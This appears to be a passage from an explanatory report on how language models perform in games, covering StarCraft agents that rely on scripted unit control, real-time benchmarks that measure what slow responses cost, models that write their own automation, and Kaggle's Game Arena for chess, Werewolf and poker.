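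These experiments used small and medium-sized models from 2024, so their figures shouldn't be applied to the models of 2026.

### StarCraft with scripted control

StarCraft requires far more execution than pressing a row of buttons, so researchers who wanted language models to play it had to leave the execution to scripts. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023), the model chooses what to build, train and research, while ordinary scripts place the buildings and control the units. The software describes the game to the model in text. Because the model is too slow to answer at every step, the software combines several observations into one summary, asks the model for an analysis and a list of orders, and queues the orders.

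GPT-4 Turbo won 12 of 20 games against the built-in opponent at the fifth of its ten levels, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 11 and Claude 2.1 won 3. All three used the same scripts, so better unit control can't explain the differences.

GPT-3.5 played better when asked for a plan. It never beat the fifth level with a basic prompt, but it won half its games with a longer prompt that led it through a situation report, an analysis and a plan. But a model could also do fairly well without writing a plan. Ma and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen 1.8B, on records of GPT-3.5's games with the written reasoning removed. It won 8 of 20 games, more than three of the five commercial models that wrote full analyses. The small models trained this way relied mostly on building large numbers of Stalkers.

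The same small model then played people in real time. It won all 10 games against a beginner and 5 of 10 against a player in the Gold league, but lost all 20 against a Grandmaster and a professional. Scripts controlled its army, so it could have lost those 20 games even if its plans were good.

Ma and colleagues argue that their agent makes more rational choices than AlphaStar. Five minutes into one game, the agent listed the Zerg buildings it had seen, inferred that Roaches might attack early, and ordered cannons and shield batteries. In the example they chose for comparison, AlphaStar built no defences against Oracles and suffered as a result.

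The agent's decision was sensible, and AlphaStar did have trouble anticipating threats. But this is weak evidence that the language model was the better strategist, because the researchers picked the examples and only the language model could explain its decisions. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, while GPT-3.5 with the longer prompt won only 8 per cent of its games against the sixth level of the built-in opponent. Scripted control accounts for some of that difference, but nobody has measured how much.

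Later systems also separate strategy from execution. To assist human players, *Adaptive Command* (2025) pairs a language model that adjusts the strategy with behaviour trees, which are hand-written rules for carrying it out. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) again uses case studies to argue that a trained model shows "human-like strategic thinking". Speed remains a problem because StarCraft produces so much information that a model reading all of it responds too slowly (*Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios*, 2026).

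A win by a system like this reflects the model and the scripts together. To find out what the model adds, an evaluator could keep the scripts and replace the model's orders with a fixed list. If the system won just as often, the model's analysis would have added nothing, however good it sounded.

### What the clock costs the models of 2026

By October 2026, language models could play games directly from the screen, using a mouse and keyboard. For *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had AI coding agents write 100 short games that require timely action. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a rotating keyboard. The researchers could slow each game or pause it while the model computed its next action.

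| Speed of the game | GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 58% | 75% |

The model solved three-quarters of the games when they were paused, so it could usually read the screen, work out what to do and click in the right place. At normal speed it solved fewer than one in ten. Extra reasoning raised its success by 17 percentage points with the games paused and by 1 point at normal speed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 5 per cent of the games at normal speed, and 57 per cent of versions the researchers had altered so that they didn't require quick action.

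One of the researchers tried 20 of the games without having seen them before and solved nine. This result comes from only one person, but it suggests that the games are hard for people too.

Speed explains less of the failure in weaker models. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, solved 6 per cent of the games at normal speed, averaged over five difficulty levels, and only 30 per cent when the games paused. On games with unfamiliar controls, a written explanation of the rules raised its success rate from 11 to 16 per cent.

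Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, found a similar gap on 50 tasks, 20 in games and 30 on simulated websites. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70 per cent of them when the clock paused while it responded and 14 per cent when the clock kept running. Some of a model's response time comes from the company's servers, so the researchers also ran a version in which the clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens (short pieces of text) the model produced. On that clock, Claude completed 44 per cent of the tasks with low reasoning effort and 30 per cent with high effort. Another model, Kimi K3, improved with more reasoning.

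The researchers also had an AI judge review 2,326 failed attempts by 12 models on the ordinary clock and assign each a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reasoned for too long | 19.0% |
| Acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted | 13.0% |
| Missed or lost track of a change | 9.0% |
| Made an error in operating the interface | 15.8% |
| Didn't finish the attempt | 20.6% |
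| Misunderstood the task, misread the screen or reasoned badly | 22.6% |

Two examples show how a model can understand a situation and still handle it badly. In Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but it spent twelve and a half seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly closed bookings for two cancelled cruises. An update then reopened one of them, and the model received a screen showing the change but moved on without closing it again.

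The Gomoku failure comes close to a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense, since the model stated the deadline and then didn't act on it. The judge has no category for actions that contradict the model's own reasoning, so we can't tell from the table how common such failures are in 2026.

Fast responses aren't enough either. The model Jev 1.13 answers in under a second, but it completed only 8 per cent of the tasks on all three attempts, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. *ROAR* (2026) reports the same pattern in multiplayer shooting games. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically took about 3.2 seconds to respond, and its average score was 0.87 when the game paused for its responses but 0.34 when the game advanced in steps of 40 milliseconds. The much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B typically responded in a tenth of a second, but it scored only 0.10 with the pauses and 0.07 without them.

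In Tang and colleagues' study, the 27 human participants succeeded in 72 per cent of their attempts at the games, compared with 31.7 per cent for the best model. They acted about every 0.9 seconds, while the models took between 3 and 11 seconds. On the websites, which had long and unfamiliar instructions, people succeeded only 7 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52 per cent. The models' weakness in games therefore doesn't mean they are worse than people at every task with a deadline.

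### Programs that act for the model

A model that responds too slowly can write a program to act for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code, its success at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 per cent. On the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key by matching its image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. Running code raised its success on the versions without time pressure only from 66 to 74 per cent, so most of the benefit came from faster execution.

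Ma and colleagues wrote their StarCraft scripts themselves, but here the model had to decide what to automate and then build the automation. Automating tasks is good strategy for a player that responds slowly. Huang and Xiao's coding agents went further and wrote complete StarCraft programs that played without the agents' involvement.

Even with code, the model's 31 per cent was far below the 75 per cent it reached when the games paused. A script needs visual information that it can extract reliably, and the model has to anticipate what the script will face. If Grok 5 played League of Legends as Musk proposed, it would have to respond much faster than these models or rely on similar scripts, and the organisers would have to decide whether to allow them.

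### Chess, Werewolf and poker

Turn-based games remove most of the time pressure, which makes them better tests of a model's choices. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind run Game Arena, where language models play each other. It began in August 2025 with a chess exhibition. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 beat Grok in the final, 4–0.

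A knockout event with so few games is weak evidence of which model is best, so the organisers based the lasting ranking on many more. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models. The organisers later told players, in a statement that Chessdom quotes, that there had been "40+" per pairing. The models received the game as text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. Keeping track of the pieces was therefore part of the test, and a model that failed to do so could lose from a good position.

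In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers talk and vote to identify the werewolves hidden among them. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in both chess and Werewolf, though newer models have appeared since. The rankings compare language models only with each other, so they don't show how the leaders would do against strong human players.

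Kelly also points to the models' written reasoning in chess, which discusses pawn structure, king safety and how freely the pieces can move. This reasoning is weaker evidence than the match results, but an evaluator could test it by having a chess engine score each move and checking whether the stated reason fits the position. Words matter more in Werewolf, because a player wins by persuading others, and the vote after an accusation shows whether it worked.
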